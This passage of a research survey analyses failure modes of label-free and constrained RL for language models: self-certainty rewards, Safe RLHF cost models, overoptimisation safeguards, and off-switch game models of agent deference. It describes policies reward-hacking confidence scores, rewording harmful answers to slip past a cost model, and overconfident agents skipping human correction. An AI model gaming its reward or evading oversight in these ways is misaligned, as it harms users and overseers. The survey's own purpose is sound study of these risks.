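The first vote had a 29% chance of going the other way, which would have moved the model towards the right answer. After two rounds there is little chance of recovery. By the fifth round, all seven samples usually agree on the wrong answer. When they do, every reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and the vote no longer changes the model. A typical KL penalty would do little to prevent this, because with a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.005$, the closed-form optimum multiplies the wrong answer's odds by $e^{200}$.

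Average accuracy can rise while this happens. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and gives the right answer with 60% probability on 70 of them and with 40% probability on the other 30. Its accuracy starts at 54%. If training makes it always give its more likely answer, its accuracy rises to 70%, but its chance of answering the other 30 correctly falls from 40% to zero. Sampling many answers and checking each one would then no longer solve those 30 questions. In real training, learning from one question also changes the answers to others, so the final accuracy could be higher or lower than 70%.

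### Intuitor and self-certainty

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, doesn't look at the final answer at all. Its only reward is self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next token as equally likely. With $V$ for the vocabulary and $U$ for the uniform distribution over it, the self-certainty of a response is

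$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi(v \mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely and has no upper limit. Because the inner sum gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, self-certainty depends heavily on how low the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. With a vocabulary of four, a model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each has a self-certainty of 2.08. A model split almost evenly between two tokens, with 0.005% on each of the others, has a self-certainty of 3.91. So self-certainty can be high even when the model is split between two continuations, one of them wrong.

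One training step goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes seven answers to a question.
2. The training program computes the self-certainty of each answer from the policy's own token probabilities.
3. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. For three answers with self-certainties of 18, 20 and 22, the advantages would be −1, 0 and +1.
4. It raises the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for the rest. A limit on the size of each change and a KL penalty keep the policy from moving too fast.

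The updated policy then writes and scores the next answers.

After 58 such steps on the MATH training problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the 500-question test MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with true answers. On a programming test not used in training for either method, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO slightly lowered it. Random rewards severely damaged the same model, so self-certainty seems to carry useful information.

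Zhao and colleagues also tried maximising self-certainty directly by gradient ascent. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while standard Intuitor stayed stable. They think this is because Intuitor uses self-certainty only as a relative weight for comparing answers, which makes it harder to inflate during training.

The gradient formula for readings that drift during training helps explain the difference. Direct optimisation includes the term that changes the readings for existing responses, so the model can raise self-certainty by sharpening its predictions on any text, right or wrong. Intuitor omits that term because it treats each self-certainty score as a fixed number, so it can raise self-certainty mainly by favouring some answers over others.

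Lu and colleagues use a small model to show that this doesn't make Intuitor safe. In it, the first token determines whether a response is correct, and the second affects only self-certainty. The policy starts with three possible first tokens.

| First token | Correct? | Initial probability | Certainty of the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | No | 80% | Lowest |
| C | Yes | 19% | Middle |
| W | No | 1% | Highest |

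Training moves probability from B to C and W, so the chance of a correct response rises from 19% to about 52%. But W has an advantage over C and eventually takes almost all the probability, so accuracy falls toward zero while self-certainty continues to rise. Every update in this example stays below a fixed limit, and the predictions for the second token never change. Relative weighting therefore doesn't prevent collapse if the most certain response is wrong. A KL penalty, which this example doesn't include, could stop the decline before it was complete.

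In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the frozen original model, instead of the current policy, to compute self-certainty throughout training. After about 100 steps, the policy learned to add an already solved problem to its answers. The easy text raised its average self-certainty, and accuracy collapsed. Surprisingly, this didn't happen when the current policy was the scorer.

The Intuitor paper concludes that updating the scorer prevents reward hacking, but its results with larger models weaken that conclusion. Even before training, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes went on to an unrelated problem after finishing the first one. Intuitor made this more common, and training collapsed even though the scorer was the current policy. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per question fixed the problem.

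### Accuracy over longer training

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models on the same MATH problems and tested them every 20 steps. They compared self-certainty with two rewards based on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are. The table gives MATH500 accuracy when self-certainty was the reward.

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
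|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Four of the five models ended below their starting accuracy. The exception had been trained heavily on mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its stronger knowledge let it reason well even as it became more certain. Results also varied with the reward. With the token-level entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 rose to 78.8% by step 80, but its accuracy on a much smaller set of competition problems fell from 50% to 31%.

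The early gains from confidence training seem to come largely from better formatting. At the start, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 steps it gave 289 right answers, all but one in the right format. After 40 steps, the number of right answers had fallen to 261 because the training had started to damage the model's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. Before training, a model might find the right answer and then keep checking it until it ran out of space. Training made words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" less common, which helped the model finish. Later in training, it tended to settle on its first idea. The instruction-tuned model began with lower entropy, so it had less underconfidence to correct, which may be why it never improved.

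They also prove that increasing self-certainty reduces entropy in a simple policy with a separate logit for each output. The derivative of self-certainty with respect to the logit of output $v$ is

$$\pi(v) - \frac{1}{|V|}$$

Outputs with above-average probability therefore become more likely, and the others less likely, whether or not they are correct. This proof applies to direct optimisation, not to the advantage-weighted method used in the paper's experiments, but entropy fell steadily in those experiments too.

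These results are hard to reconcile with the original Intuitor study. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems for about 60 steps, but one reports 61.2% on MATH500 and the other 49.6%. The difference could come from training settings, since Zhao and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model improved steadily at one learning rate and deteriorated at a rate three times higher. This sensitivity is a drawback when there are no labels for checking which setting works.

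### Selective Internal Feedback

Lu and colleagues saw a more complete collapse when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. The model's accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and its entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028. In another of their comparisons, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

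In one example, a model became more certain while its reasoning got worse. The question required the proper divisors of 284. An early version of the model listed them correctly. The final version calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list, then checked the incomplete list several times. Its wrong answer had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the earlier correct answer.

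The proposed remedy, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares answers on more than their overall average self-certainty, because that average can hide large differences between tokens. SIF ranks each answer's tokens from most to least certain and averages the scores in ten windows along the ranking. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. SIF leaves out answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips any question where all the remaining answers get the same reward.

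In the milder comparison, SIF's accuracy peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%. Its final version of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% across the 12 question sets, while Intuitor's best version averaged 43.5%. Simpler changes to Intuitor didn't prevent collapse. When it rewarded the two most certain answers in each group, accuracy peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. When it randomly discarded 40% of answers, accuracy ended at 15.1%.

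SIF's rewards depend only on the model's own probabilities and the length of its answers, so they add no outside information about which answers are right. A wrong answer would still win the comparisons if the model were highly certain throughout it. The researchers' choices, such as the 550-token minimum, add some human judgement, but only about what a useful answer generally looks like.

SIF selects somewhat better answers from the same source. Late in training, 73.3% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 71.1% of all answers. This selection probably slows the decline but doesn't remove its cause. The accuracy of SIF's training answers still fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, although Intuitor's fell much further, from 68.6% to 24.6%. Lu and colleagues ran SIF for only 115 steps on these problems and don't guarantee that it remains stable beyond that.

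### The case for using confidence

The best argument for these methods is that a model's confidence is some evidence of correctness, at least before training. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) scored solutions by the average probability a model gave to the tokens of the final answer. On a test with one correct solution and nine wrong ones per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model picked the correct one 27.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 40.2%, better than every specially trained reward model in the comparison. Across eight models, those better at mathematics tended to be better at picking correct solutions (correlation 0.83).

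The advantage was smaller when the 7-billion-parameter model chose among its own answers. Picking the most confident of 16 answers gave 72.2% on MATH500, while a plain majority vote gave 78.2%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the majority-vote score only to 79.2%.

Du and colleagues also trained another model on correct solutions with either high or low confidence, and the low-confidence ones worked better. This is some evidence against ConfClip's assumption that a confident correct answer deserves a larger reward, though the two methods train differently. The training method that Du and colleagues propose uses known answers as well as confidence. It separates right solutions from wrong ones using the known answers, then trains on the pairs with the largest differences in confidence.

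Defenders can also point out that true labels are often unavailable. Expert solutions are expensive, many tasks have no program that can check an answer, and future models may produce work that people struggle to evaluate. A method that improves a model for 20 steps without labels could still be valuable. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through the data with Intuitor, then for another with true answers. The model scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with true answers. Averaging the two signals over one pass gave 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from true answers alone.

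Used this way, confidence training needs a stopping point, and self-certainty can't provide one because it keeps rising after accuracy has peaked. A small labelled test set would often be enough to find one. With 400 questions and about 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so a fall of ten points would be easy to detect.

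## Constraints whose strength is set by a learned model

In constrained training, developers set a limit in advance, usually on harm, instead of watching for the point at which to stop. They train a cost model to score how harmful each response is, cap the average score, and add a penalty that grows while the average is above the cap and shrinks while it is below. The cost model's scores determine both which responses the penalty discourages and how strong the penalty is. If the cost model misses a harm, the penalty doesn't discourage it, and the average score is too low, which weakens the penalty.

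### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. A cost score above zero meant that a response was classed as harmful. Both models and the policy started from LLaMA-7B, so all three could share errors from pretraining.

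The aim is to maximise reward while keeping cost within a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $c$ is the cost model's. Dai and colleagues would ideally have kept every response's cost at or below zero, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost. Very safe responses can therefore offset harmful ones. With a limit of zero, for example, one response with a cost of +3 is acceptable alongside three responses that each have a cost of −1.

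Write $V = \mathbb{E}[c] - \tau$ for the estimated violation. The training method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \big\{\, \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda V \,\big\}$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary penalty on estimated cost. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k V_k$$

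where $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when $V_k$ is positive and falls when it is negative. The extra factor of $\lambda_k$ appears because the update is a gradient step on the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps the multiplier positive. Dai and colleagues estimate $V_k$ from a moving average of the cost model's own outputs, so no human judgement enters the multiplier during a training run.

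Human judgement does enter between runs, because the researchers collected new labels on the latest policy's responses and trained new reward and cost models in each of three rounds. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to make the policy misbehave. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model. The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the later two, perhaps because the new prompts led to responses that were harder to classify.

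Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave a worse balance than the adaptive multiplier did.

### How missed harm weakens the constraint

The following example applies Safe RLHF's update to invented numbers. The cost model gives +1 to responses it detects as harmful and −1 to all others. The limit on average cost is −0.6, which allows the model to detect harm in up to 20% of responses. The step size is 1, and each update uses the current average cost instead of a moving average. Throughout, 30% of responses are truly harmful, but the policy gradually replaces harms the cost model detects with harms it misses.

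| Update | Truly harmful | Recognised as harmful | Estimated violation | New multiplier | New multiplier if the cost model missed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | +0.2 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 0 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | −0.2 | 0.96 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | −0.3 | 0.72 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 30% | 0% | −0.4 | 0.54 | 6.26 |

The multiplier starts at 1 and ends at 0.54, while an accurate cost model would have raised it to 6.26 for the same amount of harm. A moving average would delay the fall but not prevent it.

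A strong penalty would not have removed the missed harms either. By the earlier covariance condition, a stronger penalty reduces harm only if harmful responses tend to have higher cost scores, and by the fifth update every response scores −1. The falling multiplier increases harm by weakening the penalty on recognised harms. If those harms earn reward, the policy can bring them back until they make up 20% of responses. If the missed harms stay at 30%, half of all responses are then harmful, even though the average estimated cost is exactly at the limit.

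Random errors in the cost model have a different effect. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of harmful responses and 10% of safe ones, whatever the policy does. With 30% true harm, it flags 34% of responses, so the estimated violation is +0.28 and the multiplier rises. The multiplier stops rising when true harm falls to 12.5%, because the model then flags 20% of responses, which is the limit. The constraint is stricter than the developers intended, but it still tightens when true harm increases. Developers could correct the limit using a small labelled sample.

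Errors in a cost model that look random at first may become systematic during training. A frozen cost model gives the same response the same score every time, so training can favour harmful responses whose cost the model underestimates. In the closed-form optimum, underestimating a response's cost by $\delta$ raises its odds as much as overestimating its reward by $\lambda\delta$.

One way to stop the multiplier from drifting is to choose it once. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model frozen and use $r - \lambda c$ to choose among its responses. They set $\lambda$ beforehand, using sampled responses to a small set of prompts. The right multiplier is at the minimum of a curve whose slope is

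$$\tau - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]$$

where the average is over the best policy for that multiplier. The slope increases with $\lambda$ at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(c)/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, so a binary search can find the point where it reaches zero. Best-of-n with this score gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods tested, and came close to methods that retrain the model.

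At the minimum, the average estimated cost equals the limit, unless the limit is already met with no penalty. So if the cost model understates every response's cost by $\delta$, the true average exceeds the limit by $\delta$, and the multiplier is too low by roughly $\beta\delta/\mathrm{Var}(c)$. Holding the multiplier constant prevents it from falling during use, but the cost model's errors can still make it too low from the start.

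### Certifiable Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored the response 0.80, which counts as harmful. It also gave 0.70 to a response that refused to explain social engineering and called it dangerous and unethical.

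On 1,000 labelled examples, Safe RLHF's cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. That is 57.8% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported. A new cost model that Pandit and colleagues trained on the same data flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and only 22 of the safe ones.

These errors are false alarms, unlike the missed harms in the example above, but a policy trained on such a cost model could learn to produce harmful responses that the cost model misses. If the score depends on wording, the policy can lower its cost by rewording a harmful response without changing its content. Pandit and colleagues report a Safe RLHF response that looks like this. Asked how to launder money through a business, the model called it illegal and not recommended, then explained that it can be done by moving the money through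 a series of accounts. But one response isn't enough to show that training caused the pattern.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the use of pairwise comparisons. With $K$ responses to a prompt, there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. In their example, two kinds of response are both safe, but people always judge one slightly more harmful. The safer kind has a fixed score of −0.9. The comparisons push the other kind's score, $c$, upwards and the labels push it downwards. The two forces balance when

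$$K\,\sigma(c) = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}\,\big(1 - \sigma(c + 0.9)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With five responses, $c$ is about 0.12, so the cost model treats a safe response as harmful.

This doesn't match the loss function that Dai and colleagues describe, which includes both responses' safety labels in every comparison. The labels then have as much weight as the comparisons, and the condition becomes $\sigma(c) = 1 - \sigma(c + 0.9)$. The solution, $c = -0.45$, is on the safe side of zero and doesn't depend on the number of responses. The cost model's sensitivity to keywords is therefore a more convincing explanation for the 422 false alarms.

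Certifiable Safe RLHF makes two changes. Its cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. A fixed penalty replaces the adaptive multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max(V, 0)$$

The penalty applies only when the average estimated cost of a batch of responses exceeds the limit. The word "certifiable" refers to a bound on the violation. Compare the best policy under this objective with any policy that meets the limit and so pays no penalty. If the best policy exceeded the limit by more than $\epsilon$, it would pay more than $\lambda\epsilon$ and would need at least that much extra reward to come out ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, this is impossible when $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. (If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.)

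The bound applies to estimated cost, not true harm. It may also be loose in practice. Pandit and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 20$, so if rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the guarantee would allow a violation of up to 0.5 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

The experimental results are stronger than the guarantee. Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each combination of cost model and penalty, then tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Human evaluators judged the results.

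| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The full method cut unsafe responses from 43% to 8.5%. Under WildGuard, a safety classifier from other researchers, the share of safe responses also rose, from 53.0% to 93.5%. The test may somewhat favour the new cost model, whose dataset included 200 prompts in the style of JailbreakBench. Part of the fixed penalty's advantage could also come from its strength. With a cost model that flags almost everything, the penalty would rarely switch off, so a constant penalty of the same size might have done as well.

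A larger penalty isn't always better. With $\lambda = 30$, the new cost model scored every response as safe, but many responses became much less helpful. The human ratings in the table are better evidence of safety than these scores, because the cost model that produced the scores also guided the training.

The fixed penalty removes the adaptive multiplier but still depends on a learned cost model, so neither design responds to harms the model misses. In the earlier example, the estimated violation is zero or negative from the second update onwards, so a fixed penalty would be off, while the adaptive multiplier would still apply some pressure. The fixed penalty is better if recognised harms return, because it switches back on at full strength as soon as they exceed the limit.

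### Oscillating multipliers

An adaptive multiplier can make cost oscillate around its limit even when the cost measure is accurate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update adds up past violations. The multiplier therefore keeps rising until cost falls to the limit, and by then it is high enough to push cost well below the limit. It then falls until cost climbs back to the limit, when it is too low to stop cost from rising further. In such a cycle, the multiplier lags behind the violation by a quarter of a period.

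Their remedy comes from PID control, a standard engineering method. It adds two terms to the running total, one proportional to the current violation and one that depends on how fast the violation is changing. In a simulated robot task, where the simulator supplied the true cost, this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. With a learned cost model, the constraint would also respond faster to false readings. In the earlier example, the proportional term would relax the constraint as soon as the policy began to replace recognised harms with missed ones.

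*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for several learned rewards and uses a method designed to make the final policy converge, not just the average over training. Even a policy that converges and meets every minimum can fall short on the qualities the rewards are meant to measure.

### Thresholds on the reward itself

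Developers can also limit how far training moves the policy, to keep it where the proxy reward is reliable. A fixed KL penalty is a crude way to do this. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead stop increasing a reward once it reaches the level where true quality starts to fall.

Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other used a classifier to check whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers estimated true quality by averaging other measures of wording and diversity. When they maximised either reward alone, estimated quality rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point. Because the rewards were correlated, the best combination of the two differed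 from their separate proxy points. A developer therefore can't find the right thresholds by testing one reward at a time.

One version of the method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward exactly at its threshold. Each reward has its own multiplier, which can become negative and push the reward back down if it overshoots. Another version only requires each reward to reach its threshold. This is simpler, but a reward can drift past its threshold while training continues on the others. Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping rewards within their useful range improved evaluation scores.

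During training, the reading is the proxy score, so it contains all of the proxy's errors. The thresholds, though, come from measurements of true quality, taken either across several training runs or at intervals during one run. These measurements show where the proxy stopped being useful in those runs, but the same average score can correspond to different levels of quality. Suppose every response from one policy has a score and quality of 2. Half of another policy's responses have a score and quality of 0, and the other half are exploits with a score of 4 and a quality of −1. Both policies have an average score of 2, but average quality is 2 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

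Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed a similar problem when they tested the method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing.

### A KL penalty weighted by certainty

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, let the policy move more freely where the starting model was unsure. For the text so far, $s$, and the next token, $a$, their penalty is

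$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(s)^m \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad J(s) = 1 - \frac{H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s))}{H_{\max}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's predictions, $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, and the exponent $m$ controls how strongly certainty affects the penalty. With a vocabulary of 16 tokens, a model that puts 99% on one token and spreads the rest evenly has a certainty $J$ of about 0.97. A model split evenly between two tokens has a certainty of 0.75. If $m = 10$, the penalty weights are 0.74 and 0.06, so the policy incurs a much smaller penalty for changing the uncertain prediction.

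The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Most errors came from a few tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit and tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. The starting model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. With the weighted penalty, the policy learned to predict these tokens correctly and became clearly more accurate than with the standard penalty, which often pulled its predictions back to those of the starting model.

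The reading comes from the frozen starting model, so it doesn't depend on the reward and training can't change it. In this experiment, a program checked each sum, so the reward had no errors that could overlap with the starting model's. With a learned reward, the weighting could be risky. The penalty would be weakest where the starting model is unsure, and that may include unfamiliar material on which the reward model is also unreliable, particularly if both come from the same base model. The penalty would also discourage training from correcting the starting model's confident mistakes. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty doesn't address overconfidence.

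### Staying where the reward data gave support

Dai, Chen and colleagues measure how well the reward model's training data cover a response, which is closer to the cause of overoptimisation. They train a language model to predict the next token in the responses in that data, and count a token as supported if the model gives it a probability above zero. A response is unsupported if any of its tokens is unsupported. A practical version needs a small cutoff above zero, because a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero.

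To test this reading, the researchers paired responses from ordinary training runs with the starting model's responses to the same prompts and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response in each pair. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training continued.

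The safeguard modifies the value function, which estimates the future reward from choosing each token. It gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. This is more selective than a KL penalty, which also discourages useful changes among supported tokens. In theory, training converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens.

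In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data for proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. With the safeguard, proxy and gold rewards rose together throughout training at all three proxy sizes. It also reached a higher gold reward than the alternatives, which included a KL penalty, the thresholds of Moskovitz and colleagues, and ensembles with worst-case and variance penalties. Most of the alternatives still overoptimised. The gold reward also kept rising at KL divergences where an ordinary KL penalty had failed.

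The reading shares much with the proxy because the reward model and the token predictor are two outputs of one network and learn from the same responses. But the token predictor is trained to predict the text itself, not which response people preferred, so the reading can detect unfamiliar text even when the reward model is confident about it.

For the same reason, it can't detect an error that the reward model learned from familiar text. The proxy was still wrong on about 24% of pairs with supported responses, and the convergence result allows the policy to exploit those errors. The experiments probably understate this problem because the gold model supplied both the labels and the measure of quality, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

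Dai, Chen and colleagues note that their method assumes a well-trained reward model. They also warn that a prompt unlike any in the reward data may have no supported responses. Every response would then get the same lowest value, so the safeguard would give the policy no guidance on which to choose.

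## Deference that lasts only while an agent is unsure of its goal

An AI agent can become less willing to let people stop it, much as a learned constraint can relax because its cost model misses a harm. Some researchers have proposed building agents that are unsure what people want, which gives the agents a reason to consult people and accept being switched off. But such an agent judges how useful people's decisions are from its own beliefs about what they want, and people most need to step in when those beliefs are wrong.

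### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put the proposal into a simple model. An agent is considering an action with value $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, while the agent only has a belief about it. The agent wants whatever is best for the person and has three options:

- bypass the person and act, which is worth $U$
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
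- propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the agent off.

A rational person allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so the third option is worth $\max(U,0)$. Without the person, the agent would act if it expected a positive value and switch itself off otherwise. The gain from deferring is therefore

$$G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

where both averages use the agent's own belief. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's decision works like a free piece of information, which can't make a choice worse on average.

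For a normal belief with mean $m \ge 0$ and standard deviation $s$, the gain is

$$G = s\,\phi(m/s) - m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability. The table shows the gain when the mean is 1.

| Standard deviation | Agent's probability that the action is harmful | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
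| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

If asking costs 0.001, the agent in the last row acts without asking. Suppose the action's true value is −5. A person would stop it and prevent a loss of 5, but the agent still puts the gain from deferring at 0.000002, because the true value appears nowhere in its calculation. Its belief about the action is wrong, and the same belief tells it that correction is almost worthless. An agent with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 would have asked. (Deployed systems that ask for help when their confidence falls below a threshold follow a simpler version of this rule.)

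### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who sometimes choose wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. Let $h(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$. For a normal belief, the gain becomes

$$G = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[h'(U)] - |m|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

A correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess. The derivative $h'$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and the formula multiplies it by the agent's variance. The more certain the agent is, the less it gains from the person's knowledge and the more likely it is to treat a correction as a mistake. This is sometimes the right response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

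Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the result to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They model a person who may err as a rational player whose goal is sometimes reversed. The agent's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability $p_+$ that the action is good, its average values $e_+$ if good and $e_-$ if bad, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that the person decides correctly in each case. With $p_- = 1 - p_+$, asking beats acting if

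$$p_-\,r_-\,|e_-| > p_+\,(1-r_+)\,e_+$$

The left side is the expected harm that the person would stop, and the right side is the expected benefit that they would wrongly block. (The paper's printed theorem uses the probability of a correct decision in one place where its proof uses the probability of a mistake. The condition here follows the proof.)

Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one is worth −10, and the person is right 90% of the time. The agent should ask the person before acting if it estimates the probability of harm to be above about 1.1%. If the true probability is 5% but the agent estimates 0.5%, it will act without asking.

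A rational person can also be worse placed than the agent to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which only the person knows which version of an operating system is running, and only the agent knows which version some file-deletion code suits. Running the older code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running the newer code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If the agent always asks, the pair can average at most 1. They average 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. In some games, giving the person more information makes the agent defer less.

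### Learning from stated preferences

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the agent forms its belief about a person's tastes from a set of choices the person sends it, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The agent then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. The table shows when asking is best, assuming that communication is free.

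| | Agent is certain | Agent is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person is rational | Asking ties with the best alternative | Asking is best |
| Person makes mistakes | Asking is never best | Depends on the amount of uncertainty and error |

An agent that is certain of its goal never asks a person for input if communication has any downside, even when the person is rational. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an agent that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three methods that also estimated uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions.

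Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give no measure of uncertainty. Such a measure is necessary for deference but not sufficient. They point out that the result for an agent with no uncertainty holds whether or not its estimate is right. Their proofs also assume that the person and the agent share a correct prior, the belief the agent holds before seeing any choices, which they consider unlikely in practice.

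Common ways of collecting preferences could also make people seem less reliable than they are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who must choose between two answers that they can't rank. The person may choose differently each time, and an agent that assumes people can rank all options will treat the inconsistency as error. That would give the agent less reason to defer, so Benavoli et al. propose letting people say that two options are incomparable.

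### An agent with the wrong model

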